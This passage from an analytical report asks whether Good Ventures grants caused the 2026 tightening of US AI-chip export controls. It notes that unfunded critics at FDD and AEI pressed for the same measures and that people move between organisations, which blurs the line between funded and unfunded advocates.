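The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) do not appear among the Good Ventures grants in the public records described earlier, though either may share donors with the groups that do. People at both asked for much the same things as those groups. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) describes an April briefing for congressional staff by FDD's Craig Singleton and AEI's Ryan Fedasiuk. They argued that Congress should tighten the controls because of smuggling, including more than $2.5 billion of servers in one indictment. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that Fedasiuk also wanted chips to have a chain of custody at least as good as that of "a pair of sneakers".

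David Feith, whom Trump had appointed and then fired, urged senators in June to adopt stronger rules and enforce them better (Feith, 2026). After the scandal, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China in an AEI article, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. The article came out a week after the new rule, so it could not have influenced the rule, but Scissors and Wong did not need Good Ventures money to reach their view.

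These critics make it hard to credit the funder with the tightening of November 2026. Without its grants, there would still have been a House bill, a strong Chinese model, a dispute between two cabinet members and a scandal at Nvidia. The same facts undermine the other side's accusation. According to Rhodium, Sacks described Huang's fall as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Those allies may have welcomed it, but they did not create Megaspeed or delay its listing, and many people who wanted stricter controls were concerned about China's army and had little interest in AI safety.

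A list of grants also doesn't cleanly separate funded critics from unfunded ones. Fedasiuk was a research analyst at CSET before joining AEI, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress signed the same letter on the H20 as Feith and several FDD staff. People take expertise with them when they change jobs, and allies read one another's drafts. Treating Fedasiuk as wholly independent of foundation money would therefore understate what the grants achieved, but not every former CSET employee is a product of that funding.
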